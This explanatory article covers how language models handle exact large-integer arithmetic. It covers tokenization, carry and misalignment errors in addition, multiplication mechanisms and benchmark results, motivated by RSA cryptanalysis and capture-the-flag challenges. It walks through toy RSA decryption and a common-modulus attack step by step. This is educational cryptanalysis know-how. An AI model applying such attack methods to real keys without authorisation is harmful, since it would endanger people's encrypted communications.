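# Exact large-integer arithmetic in language models and the use of computer algebra tools for cryptanalysis

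## The exact calculations that cryptanalysis needs

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to recover an encrypted message or its secret key without being given the key. For the public-key ciphers that secure much of the internet's traffic, much of this work is exact arithmetic on whole numbers hundreds of digits long. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, can often name the right attack on a weak cipher, but they are much less reliable at multiplying two long numbers in the text they generate. A model can get around this by writing a short program for a computer to run, since ordinary software handles integers of almost any length without error.

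### Remainders, inverses and factors

Most of the arithmetic concerns remainders. Dividing 100 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, because 14 × 7 = 98. Mathematicians write this as 100 mod 7 = 2 and call 7 the modulus. A clock face works mod 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Addition and multiplication work much as usual under a modulus. The result is the same whether the remainder is taken after every step or only at the end, but taking it after every step keeps the numbers small. The power 44^23 has 38 digits, but if the remainder mod 187 is taken after each multiplication, no number in the calculation exceeds 186 × 186 = 34,596.

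Modular arithmetic has no fractions, so instead of dividing by a number, one multiplies by its modular inverse, the number whose product with the original leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the modulus. The inverse of 3 mod 7 is 5, since 3 × 5 = 15 = 2 × 7 + 1. Some numbers have no inverse. For example, 2 has none mod 10, because every multiple of 2 leaves an even remainder, never 1. A number has an inverse exactly when its greatest common divisor (gcd) with the modulus, the largest number that divides both, is 1.

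Euclid's algorithm finds the gcd of two numbers by dividing the larger by the smaller, then repeating with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is zero. For 187 and 44, the first step gives 187 = 4 × 44 + 11 and the second gives 44 = 4 × 11, so the gcd is 11. Working backwards through the steps gives modular inverses. For 160 and 7, the divisions are 160 = 22 × 7 + 6 and 7 = 6 + 1. Then 1 = 7 − 6 = 7 − (160 − 22 × 7) = 23 × 7 − 160, so 23 is the inverse of 7 mod 160. A computer does these calculations in a small fraction of a second even when the numbers have hundreds of digits.

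Factoring, which means writing a number as a product of primes, can be hard when the number is large. A small number like 187 can be factored by trying the primes in order. It isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, but dividing it by 11 gives 17, which is also prime. This search never has to go past the number's square root, which for 187 is a little under 14. But the square root of a 617-digit number has 309 digits, and no computer could try all the primes up to it. Much faster methods exist, but the published ones for ordinary computers still slow down steeply as the number grows.

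### RSA with two small primes

RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1977, relies on the fact that it is easy to multiply two large primes but hard to factor their product. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models handle cryptography, includes a multiple-choice question about RSA with numbers small enough to work through by hand.

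The owner of the key picks two primes, p = 11 and q = 17, and multiplies them to get n = 187. The owner then computes φ = (p − 1)(q − 1) = 10 × 16 = 160 and chooses a public exponent e that shares no factor with φ, here 7. The private exponent d is the inverse of e mod φ, which is 23, as worked out above. The owner publishes n and e and keeps p, q, φ and d secret.

To encrypt a message m, which must be a number smaller than n, the sender computes m^e mod n. The message 22 becomes 22^7 mod 187 = 44. The owner decrypts it by computing 44^23 mod 187, which gives 22. This works because 7 × 23 = 161 is one more than φ, and raising any number to the power 161 returns the same number mod 187. Encryption and decryption both use modular exponentiation, which means computing the remainder of a power. Software does this by repeated squaring, taking the remainder at each step.

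An eavesdropper sees the modulus 187, the public exponent 7 and the ciphertext 44. The obvious attack is to factor 187, then compute φ from the factors and invert 7 modulo φ, as the owner did. In this small example, Euclid's algorithm also reveals one of the secret primes in two steps, because the gcd of 44 and 187 is 11. About one message in seven would reveal a factor this way when n is 187, but the chance is negligible for a modulus of realistic size.

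### How large the real numbers are

RSA keys in use today typically have a modulus of 2048 to 4096 bits (binary digits). A 2048-bit modulus has 617 decimal digits. Its two prime factors have about 308 digits each, and the private exponent is usually about as long as the modulus.

Nobody has publicly factored a number of that kind at that size. Starting in 1991, RSA Laboratories published challenge numbers, each the product of two primes. The largest factored so far has 896 bits, or 270 digits. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives its two 135-digit factors and dates the result, obtained with Claude, to September 19, 2026. The computation took roughly 30 years of processor time, spread over many graphics processors (GPUs) for ten days. Amateurs can now factor smaller numbers. Heinrichs and Januszewski, in *cuda-mpqs*, describe a program that factored challenge numbers of 110 and 120 digits on consumer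 hardware.

Checking a factorization takes very little computation. In September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit factor of the 260-digit challenge number. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* notes that anyone could confirm it with a single division. The last few digits can be checked by hand. Weis's two factors end in 7919 and 3489, whose product is 27,629,391, and RSA-896 does end in 9391. This rules out some mistakes but not errors in the higher digits, so confirming the factorization requires multiplying the factors in full.

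The gap between 896 bits and 2,048 bits is large because the difficulty grows much faster than the length, but it would be rash to treat it as a guarantee. In December, Anthropic (2026) reported in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but they backed the US government's call to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers. They said the weaknesses do not affect these ciphers.

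### Why every digit has to be right

Knowing a number's approximate size is almost no help in finding its remainder. The square of 44 is 1,936, and someone working out the area of a floor could call it 1,900 or 2,000 without much harm. But the remainders of 1,900, 1,936 and 2,000 mod 187 are 30, 66 and 130.

The same is true of a whole decryption. Each of the lower rows in the table below has one digit changed in the calculation that should return the message 22.

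| Calculation | What is wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 44^23 mod 187 | nothing | 22 |
| 45^23 mod 187 | ciphertext off by 1 | 122 |
| 44^24 mod 187 | private exponent off by 1 | 33 |
| 44^23 mod 197 | middle digit of the modulus | 145 |

None of the wrong results is usefully close to 22, and none is obviously wrong. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, got this question wrong after calculating an intermediate remainder as 65 instead of 66. In practice, the message is normally text converted into a number, so a failed decryption ends in gibberish, which shows that there was an error but not which digit was wrong or at which step.

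Errors become more likely as numbers get longer. Suppose a person or a program gets each digit of an answer right 99.9% of the time, and errors are independent. A 617-digit answer is then completely right about 54% of the time. Decryption with a 2048-bit key takes more than two thousand multiplications of such numbers, each starting from the result of the one before, so an accuracy that would be excellent in most uses of a language model gives almost no chance of a correct message. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so these figures only show the rough scale of the problem.

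### Capture-the-flag challenges

Much of the evidence on how models handle such calculations comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are security puzzles with a deliberately planted weakness. The solver proves success by recovering a secret string called the flag. In a typical cryptographic challenge, the solver receives the source code of a flawed encryption program and a file containing its output. Wang and colleagues collected 150 such challenges, mostly from competitions held since 2023. Of these, 73 provide all the necessary files at the start, and the other 77 require exchanging messages with a running server.

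One of their examples comes from the 2023 BlueHens CTF. The file main.py generates two 512-bit primes and encrypts the same message twice under the same modulus n, with exponents 71 and 101. The file output.txt lists n, the exponents and both ciphertexts. Factoring n, which has 308 digits, would be impractical, but the encryption is weak because it reuses the modulus.

Running Euclid's algorithm in reverse on 71 and 101 gives 37 × 71 − 26 × 101 = 1. The solver can therefore recover the message by raising the first ciphertext to the power 37, raising the inverse of the second to the power 26, and multiplying the results mod n, because the exponents combine to 1. For example, with n = 187, the message 5 encrypts to 146 with exponent 7 and to 125 with exponent 3. Since 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, the solver multiplies the first ciphertext by the inverse of the second twice. The inverse of 125 mod 187 is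 3, and 146 × 3 × 3 = 1,314 = 7 × 187 + 5, which leaves the message 5 as the remainder.

The idea can be explained in a paragraph and is well known enough that it may have appeared many times in a model's training data. Carrying it out on the real challenge is harder because it requires inverting a number of about 308 digits and then doing a series of multiplications, each followed by a reduction mod n, without any errors.

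A model can attempt this in two ways. It can work in text, calculating only by generating tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Every intermediate number must then appear in the written working or remain implicit inside the model, and no other program checks it. Or the model can write a program and run it in a code interpreter, which returns the output. In Python, the most common programming language in these challenges, the whole attack above takes a few lines.

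Solving a challenge usually takes more than one program, so researchers tend to run the model as an agent: it chooses an action, the environment carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next. Wang and colleagues let the model run a command, create a file, ask for its recovered flag to be checked, or give up. An attempt fails if the model hasn't found the correct flag after 100 actions. They used this arrangement for the CTF challenges because the puzzles often require calculations with large numbers, which language models do poorly. They judged the arithmetic in the multiple-choice questions, including the one with n = 187, to be light enough to do without a calculator, so they didn't allow one.

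Besides plain Python, three tools matter for this work. SageMath is an open-source computer algebra system, built on Python, that calculates exactly with integers, polynomials and other algebraic objects. The solver z3 searches for values that satisfy logical and arithmetic constraints. RsaCtfTool takes an RSA public key and tries known attacks on weak keys.

This division of labor raises the question of what goes wrong, digit by digit, when a model does the arithmetic in text. It also raises the question of what can still go wrong when software does the arithmetic, because the model still has to choose the attack, enter the right numbers into the program and judge whether the output makes sense.

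## How models read long numbers and why addition goes wrong

Before a language model receives a number, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list. The model receives each token's position in that list instead of the digits themselves. It also writes its answer in tokens, one at a time from left to right. Both the tokenization and the writing order cause problems even in addition, the simplest calculation that RSA needs.

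### How a tokenizer splits a number

OpenAI's tokenizers split a number into groups of three digits, starting from the left. Any one or two digits left over form a shorter token, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The vocabulary needs only 1,110 entries to cover every string of one, two or three digits. Glama, a software directory, hosts a copy of the code that contains this rule. The program documented in Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1* splits numbers into single digits for Qwen2, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so 1234567 becomes seven tokens.

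Developers disagree about which scheme is better. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Google's PaLM, Meta's early Llama models and the Qwen family as using one token per digit, and OpenAI's open-weight models and the newer Llamas as using one token for up to three digits. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), a Google study, Bie, Dick and colleagues inferred the schemes of some closed models from the token counts that the companies' software reports. Three extra digits added one token for Claude Opus 4.1, while each extra digit added one for Gemini 2.5.

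A 617-digit RSA modulus becomes 617 tokens when a model reads it digit by digit, but only 206 when it reads the digits in groups of three (205 three-digit tokens followed by one two-digit token). Grouping hides the individual digits, so the model has to learn from examples that the token for 578 stands for a 5, a 7 and an 8.

Cryptographic software often prints keys in hexadecimal, which writes numbers in base 16 with the letters a to f as extra digits. OpenAI's rule separates letters from digits, so the string 3fa91c07 first breaks into 3, fa, 91, c and 07. Changing the a to a 7 gives 3f791c07, which breaks into 3, f, 791, c and 07. The split therefore depends on which digits are letters as well as on the number's length. The addition tests described below used decimal numbers, so they don't measure how much harm this does.

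### Groups that fail to line up

Students learn to add numbers by writing one above the other with the units in the same column. Grouping digits from the left makes this alignment awkward, because the value of a token depends on how many digits come after it. The table shows the sum 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536 with the digits grouped from each end.

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
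|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Sum | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

Grouping digits in threes from the right splits 830208 + 352945 = 1183153 into 830|208 + 352|945 = 1|183|153. Each token of the sum then depends on the tokens in the same position, plus a possible carry. Grouping from the left splits the sum into 118|315|3 instead, because its extra digit shifts every group. To write 315, the model needs the last digits of 830 and 352, the first two digits of 208 and 945, and the carry from adding the final 8 and 5.

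Token boundaries may not line up between numbers of different lengths. An attacker who has factored an RSA modulus n into p and q can compute φ as n − (p + q) + 1. If the primes have 1,024 bits each and n has 617 digits, then p + q has 309 digits, which fill 103 three-digit tokens. The last token of n holds two digits and the last token of p + q holds three, so the three-digit groups in the two numbers are offset by one column.

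Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, measured how much this reduced the accuracy of 2023 models. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, each preceded by eight solved examples. In some prompts, they used commas to separate the digits into groups of three from the right. Each comma gets its own token, so the tokenizer had to group the digits the same way. With commas, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. In GPT-3.5, spaces, periods, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well, so the gain did not come from commas being the usual separator in large numbers. Adding tokens without changing the grouping to right-to-left did not produce the gain.

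With left-to-right grouping, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of answers right when the sum had more digits than either number being added. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were correct but the fourth, which begins the second token, was wrong. The model could avoid the problem by copying out the question with separators before answering, which worked almost as well as being given the separators. The effect was much weaker in a June 2023 version of GPT-4 but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo later that year.

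### Ten thousand sums

Bie and colleagues published the most detailed account of addition errors in February 2026, based on tests of models mostly released in 2025. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random pairs of numbers of that length and asked every model for the sum, with the instruction "Write just the answer." They counted a response as correct if any number in it was the right sum.

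Every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most models already made errors noticeably often at 20 digits. The decline was uneven, and some models did better at certain lengths than at slightly shorter ones.

Two kinds of mistake account for most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if the digits of one had shifted left or right. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum produced by a shift of up to ten places. They required only six because models tend to make further errors as they continue. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time, so few of the matches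 can be accidental.

A model makes a close-carry error when it carries from a column that sums to 9, or doesn't carry from one that sums to 10, counting any carry into the column. In 10 + 19 = 29, the units sum to 9, and a model that carries writes an answer in the thirties. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units sum to 10, and a model that doesn't carry writes an answer in the twenties. Bie and colleagues examined only the leftmost wrong digit, because the model writes from left to right and an early error can affect later digits.

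| Model | Digits per token | Errors that fit either type |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's were misalignments. Some of the remaining errors were runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the correct sum and sometimes thousands of digits long. A close-carry error usually left only a few digits wrong and a misalignment could corrupt almost all of them, but either is enough to ruin a decryption.

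Several findings link misalignment to tokens. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which is when its tokenizer leaves no shorter token at the end. The rate of misalignment in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also rose and fell with a period of three digits, a pattern absent in the models with one token per digit. The most common shift was the width of one full token, which is three digits for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o and one digit for the Gemini and Gemma models. A 617-digit modulus is two digits longer than a multiple of three, so it is among the less favorable lengths if the pattern continues that far.

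But uneven groups can't be the whole explanation, because the models with one token per digit never have a shorter token at the end, yet they misaligned numbers more often overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may reduce misalignment, and that the shorter token at the end takes away part of the benefit. This seems plausible, since a model that reads a 100-digit number in threes has to align only 34 tokens instead of 100. But the comparison is weak evidence either way, because all the models with one token per digit in the study came from Google and all the others from OpenAI or Anthropic, so differences in training could produce the same result.

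Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, avoided that problem by training small models from scratch that differed only in their tokens. The models added three-digit numbers written in reverse, with the units first. To answer 347 + 231 with a single token, a model must work out all three digits of 578 at once. With one token per digit, it can work them out one at a time, and it gets separate feedback on each during training. Baeumel and colleagues also trained mixed models, which read each number as one token and wrote one token per digit, or vice versa. How fast and how reliably a model learned depended mainly on the tokens it wrote.

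The final scores showed that the input format mattered as well. Among the five best trained copies of each kind, models that used whole-number tokens throughout averaged 85.3%, while models that read single digits and wrote whole numbers averaged 98.9%. This result does not contradict the Google study's finding on misalignment, because two three-digit numbers are easy to line up under either scheme and the models never have to keep dozens of tokens aligned.

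The Google study only tested sums of two numbers with the same length, so their tokens always lined up. Cryptanalysis also involves calculations such as n − (p + q), which combine a long number with a much shorter one, and error rates might well be higher on those.

### Why the close carries are hard

A person adding on paper starts with the units and always knows the carry before writing the next digit. A model that writes its answer directly starts with the leading digit, so it must write that digit before any of the lower digits that decide it. Even a change in the units can alter the leading digit. The sum of 444,445 and 555,554 is 999,999, but if the last digit of the second number is 5 instead of 4, the sum is 1,000,000.

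*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting errors as rounding mistakes. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens and units add up to 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, which is 1.51 hundreds, so the correct carry is 1. According to the paper, the model estimates this value slightly inaccurately and rounds it down. Estimates of 1.4 and 1.7 both give the correct carry, but if the true value is 0.98 or 1.03, a small inaccuracy can move the estimate to the other side of 1 and make the carry wrong.

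They tested this on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The errors clustered where the true value was close to a whole number and were rare elsewhere. For sums of two numbers, Bie and colleagues define a close carry as a value from 0.9 up to 1.1, so the two studies link errors to the same columns. The account seems specific to addition, because Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found in *Close enough?* that it did not fit errors in multiplication.

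This also explains why the number of carries is a poor guide to difficulty. Singh and Strouse found no clear relation between carry count and GPT-3.5's accuracy. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports results on short sums for three versions of a model, saved at different stages of training. Their accuracy was highest, at 96.8% to 100%, when a carry ran through every column, and lowest, at 65.6% to 73.8%, when the digits looked likely to produce a long run of carries but did not.

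### How carry errors add up

Close carries, where a column totals 9 or 10, are common. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 sum to 9 and 9 sum to 10, so 19 pairs produce a close carry if nothing comes in from the right. If a carry does come in, the digits must sum to 8 or 9, and again 19 pairs qualify. On average, 19% of the columns in the sum of two random numbers are therefore close carries, or about 19 columns in a 100-digit sum and 117 in a 617-digit one.

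Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong independently with probability p and makes no other errors. It then gets all n close carries right with probability (1 − p)^n. At an illustrative error rate of 2%, it gets a 100-digit sum with 19 close carries right with probability 0.98^19, or about 68%. For a 617-digit sum with 117 close carries, the probability is 0.98^117, or about 9%. To get 90% of these 617-digit sums right, the model would have to make fewer than one error in every 1,100 close carries.

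Bie and colleagues tested whether errors are independent on sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits. For each model, they chose p, the chance of an error at each close carry, to match the observed share of correct answers. Because this made the formula's success rate match automatically, they tested the formula on where the first error fell. If errors are independent, the chance that a model gets exactly i close carries right and then fails is p(1 − p)^i. The observed positions often followed this curve closely, most of all for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely than predicted to fail at the last close carry, perhaps because they are generally more accurate on the final digits. The formula also leaves out misalignment, so it would overstate the chance of a correct sum for a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro.

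### Longer working and the models of late 2026

The instruction to write only the answer matters because a model that writes out its working can copy the digits into columns, start from the units and record each carry, so it does not have to guess the first digit. Some models in the Google study can reason at length before they reply, but Bie and colleagues do not state how much reasoning they allowed. Their figures are best read as describing how models from 2025 and earlier did when asked for only the sum.

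Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested Gemini 3 at its minimum and high thinking settings. On numbers longer than the usual range, the high setting raised accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0% but used about 21 times as many tokens. On numbers of ordinary length, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 86.4%, so extra thinking can also introduce mistakes. The questions covered 44 combinations of task and number format, including comparisons and fractions, so the gain on addition alone may be different.

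Models have also become more accurate when they answer without written working. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right under this condition. It also reports that Gemini 3 Flash's score on a set of arithmetic problems rose from 51.0% to 61.7% when the prompt included a meaningless count from 1 to 100. Singh and Strouse had found no such benefit from extra tokens in GPT-3.5. Newer models apparently make some use of the additional processing even when the tokens are unrelated to the problem.

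Most recently, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested ten language models on sums of up to 1,000 digits. The frontier models and the larger open-weight ones used a high reasoning setting and could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The table gives the number of correct sums out of 20 for six of them, as of October 31, 2026.

| Model | 10 digits | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
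| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 20 | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The three frontier models made no mistakes at 100 digits, where the models in the Google study had been unreliable. With only twenty sums, a perfect score is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Their errors came at 300 and 1,000 digits, and a 617-digit modulus lies between those lengths.

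Nine of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 errors, and most of the open-weight models' errors, occurred because the model ran out of tokens before finishing. A user can see when this happens. But GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 always finished well within the limit, and their wrong answers looked just like their right ones. Those wrong answers differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits. A single wrong digit could come from one missed carry, and hundreds look more like the result of misaligning the numbers, although Mohsenvand's counts do not separate the two causes.

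Mohsenvand's own system suggests that a large part of the difficulty is keeping track of the column and the carry. It uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that got none of the ten-digit sums right by itself. Mohsenvand trained it to read a picture of a single column, containing two digits and a carry, and output the column's sum. An ordinary program moves from column to column and records the results. Only 242 such pictures are possible, so one can check them all, and if the model handles each one correctly, the system will add numbers of any length without error. The model passed this check, and the system got all 100 test sums right. The training also taught the model its addition table, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of alignment, but the program did take over the tracking of columns and carries, where the larger models make mistakes.

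## How models produce the digits of a product

Each digit in the sum of two numbers depends on two other digits and a carry of at most 1. Most digits of a product depend on several smaller products and a carry that can be much larger. The table shows the long multiplication for 592 × 392 = 232,064, starting from the units.

| Column | Digit products | Total with carry | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
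| Units | 2×2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Tens | 9×2 + 2×9 | 36 | 6 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 5×2 + 9×9 + 2×3 | 97 + 3 = 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Thousands | 5×9 + 9×3 | 72 + 10 = 82 | 2 | 8 |
| Ten thousands | 5×3 | 15 + 8 = 23 | 3 | 2 |

The last carry becomes the leading 2. When both numbers have 617 digits, the middle column contains 617 products of digit pairs, which can add up to almost 50,000, and the carry to the next column is typically more than 1,000.

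### The first digit and the last

The last digit of 592 × 392 needs only one multiplication, 2 × 2 = 4. The first digit of a product can depend on every digit of both numbers. For example, 316 × 316 is 99,856, but 317 × 317 is 100,489. A person doing long multiplication therefore gets the last digit immediately and the first one only at the end.

*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) reports the opposite pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, small open-weight models from 2023. The models had to answer without written working. To measure their confidence, the researchers ran each problem many times while randomly switching off parts of the network. On 592 × 392, two sizes of Llama 2 confidently began the answer with the correct digit, 2, but wrote the correct last digit, 4, in only about 20% of runs. On products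 of two five-digit numbers, Mistral-7B gave the correct first digit an average probability of 99% and the correct last digit 22%.

Gambardella and colleagues think the models get the first digit by rounding. Rounding the example gives 600 × 400 = 240,000, which is 3.4% too high but begins with the right digit. An estimate like this contains no information about the last digit.

The models' difficulty with the last digit is harder to explain, because a model could get it right by memorizing the multiplication table. When the researchers supplied all the earlier digits correctly, the larger Llama 2 model's average probability for the last digit of a five-digit product rose from 13% to 43%, even though the last digit doesn't depend on the others. Part of the cause may be that the models failed to track the answer's length. On 592 × 392, which has a six-digit product, their most common output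 in the sixth position was the marker that ends the answer.

### Signals for size and signals for remainders

Other researchers have studied how models represent numbers internally, mostly using short sums. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, to add numbers up to 260. They found that it relied on Fourier features, which are signals that repeat at regular intervals as numbers increase. A signal with period 10 has the same value for 8, 18 and 108, so it identifies the last digit. A signal with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. Signals with much longer periods change slowly and indicate a number's rough size.

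For 15 + 93, some layers of the network raise the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raise the scores of all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8. The model answers 108 because that number scores well in all these ways. To test this, Zhou and colleagues removed the low-frequency signals from the layers that process each token separately. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 35.9%, and the answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Removing the high-frequency signals from the attention layers, which move information between tokens, lowered accuracy to 78.4% and produced errors smaller than 6.

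Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a similar representation as a helix. It combines a straight line, along which numbers increase, with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A model can add by rotation, much as turning a clock hand forward three hours and then another four turns it seven hours in total. Multiplication does not correspond to an equally simple rotation.

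The helix also fits multiplication less well than addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a model's internal state for a number with the fitted helix and measured how strongly this pushed the model toward the right answer. For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the full state, more than a generic fit with the same number of dimensions. For multiplication by 1.5, it had 66%, and the generic fit did better. Zhou and colleagues found periodic signals in a copy of GPT-2-XL trained on products up to 10,000, but that model reached only 74.6% accuracy.

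In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that periodic signals are only part of the mechanism. They found that models combine many simple rules, each carried out by a single neuron. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and their combined effect gives the correct answer the highest score. About 200 neurons per layer were enough to reproduce most of the behavior for one operation. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, which suggests that a model good at addition won't necessarily be good at multiplication.

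According to Bolton and colleagues, Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models such as Llama 3 8B that store a three-digit number as one token. The table lists the models used for the other findings.

| Finding | Models | Calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic signals (Zhou and colleagues) | GPT-2-XL after extra training; GPT-J and Phi-2 with solved examples in the prompt | Sums of numbers up to 260; products up to 10,000 for GPT-2-XL |
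| Helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Mainly sums of numbers up to 99 |
| Collection of simple rules (Nikankin and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | All four operations, with numbers and answers up to about 1,000 |

None of these models is a frontier model of 2026. Zhou and colleagues also report that every wrong sum they saw from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was off by a multiple of 10. One would expect this if the signals for the last digit worked and those for size failed, but the evidence is indirect because outside researchers cannot inspect those models' internal states.

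There is also little evidence on carries, which matter most in long calculations. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* notes that most earlier studies left them out. In Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, carries could be read from the internal states. But when the author altered those states to change a carry from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, one method produced the expected answer in at most 12.5% of 64 test pairs, and another never did. The readable signal may therefore not be the one the model uses.

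### Wrong products that are nearly right

In October 2026, Bolton and colleagues published a study of the errors models make in multiplication. They gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one digit to three digits by four, and asked for the answer without intermediate steps. Accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of its answers right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. It wrote 3,542 wrong digits in the tens column, and 92.7% of them had the same parity as the correct digit. Random wrong digits would match parity 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine other digits have the same parity as the correct one. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, 64% and 85% of the wrong digits, respectively, were off by exactly one, which suggests faulty carries.

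The tens-column pattern fits the idea that a period-2 signal can survive when the exact digit is lost. But Bolton and colleagues did not look inside the models. The effect was also much weaker in other models, at 69.5% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, 67.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and chance level for the Llama and Gemma models, so it may be specific to one model family.

The study also tested whether the rounding account of addition errors by Wen and colleagues, known as the noisy quantization model, applies to multiplication. The value that a language model rounds down to get the carry, called the carry potential, is

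Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the total of the digit products in the next column to the right, before any carry, r₂ is the total in the column after that, and so on. For the thousands column of 592 × 392, this gives 97/10 + 36/100 + 4/1000 = 10.064, so the carry is 10. An estimate that is too low by 0.1 would round down to 9 and make the thousands digit 1 instead of 2.

Bolton and colleagues found that the noisy quantization model did not fit Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit products. It predicts that errors are common at values such as 10.064 and rare at values such as 10.5, but the errors showed no such pattern. Even the best-fitting version predicted the error rates worse than a constant rate did. A likely reason is that Qwen also has to find several products and add them, so mistakes can arise before any carrying. The carry potential also varies much more, reaching 17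 for two-digit products but staying below 3 in a sum of three numbers. Carries still matter, since accuracy was generally highest on problems without them.

An average error of 1.1% would be good for a rough estimate, but it makes the result useless for cryptanalysis. One percent of a 617-digit number is a 615-digit number, so more than 10^614 whole numbers lie within that distance of the correct answer. Knowing whether the answer is odd or even only halves the number of candidates. If the product is an intermediate step in a calculation mod n, the remainder would be effectively random, because the product of two 617-digit numbers has up to 1,234 digits and a 1% error in it is vastly larger than n.

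### Teaching a model to write the steps

A model that must give the whole product at once has nowhere to write down its intermediate results. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that models trained in the standard way stayed below 1% accuracy on multiplication, while a model trained by implicit chain of thought reached 100%. That method begins with written steps and gradually removes them, so the model learns to keep the intermediate results internally. With standard training, networks with two to twelve layers all failed to multiply two four-digit numbers, according to the University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful LLMs learn multiplication*.

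The more obvious remedy is to leave the steps in the answer. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) splits long multiplication into four tasks that a model can learn separately: multiplying two digits, adding the carry, extracting a digit and placing a digit to the left of the answer so far. To multiply 5,847 by 2, the model starts with 7 × 2 = 14, writes 4 and carries 1. It then computes 4 × 2 + 1 = 9 and continues until it reaches 11,694.

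Showing a model the method in the prompt can also help. In a very small test reported in *Large Language Models* (2026), a model got one of three products right by itself and all three after seeing a worked example. Without the example, it gave 26,911 instead of 26,611 for 299 × 89, and 24,072 instead of 24,192 for 378 × 64. Both answers had the correct first two digits and last digit, and the errors were in the middle, where a column combines the most digit products.

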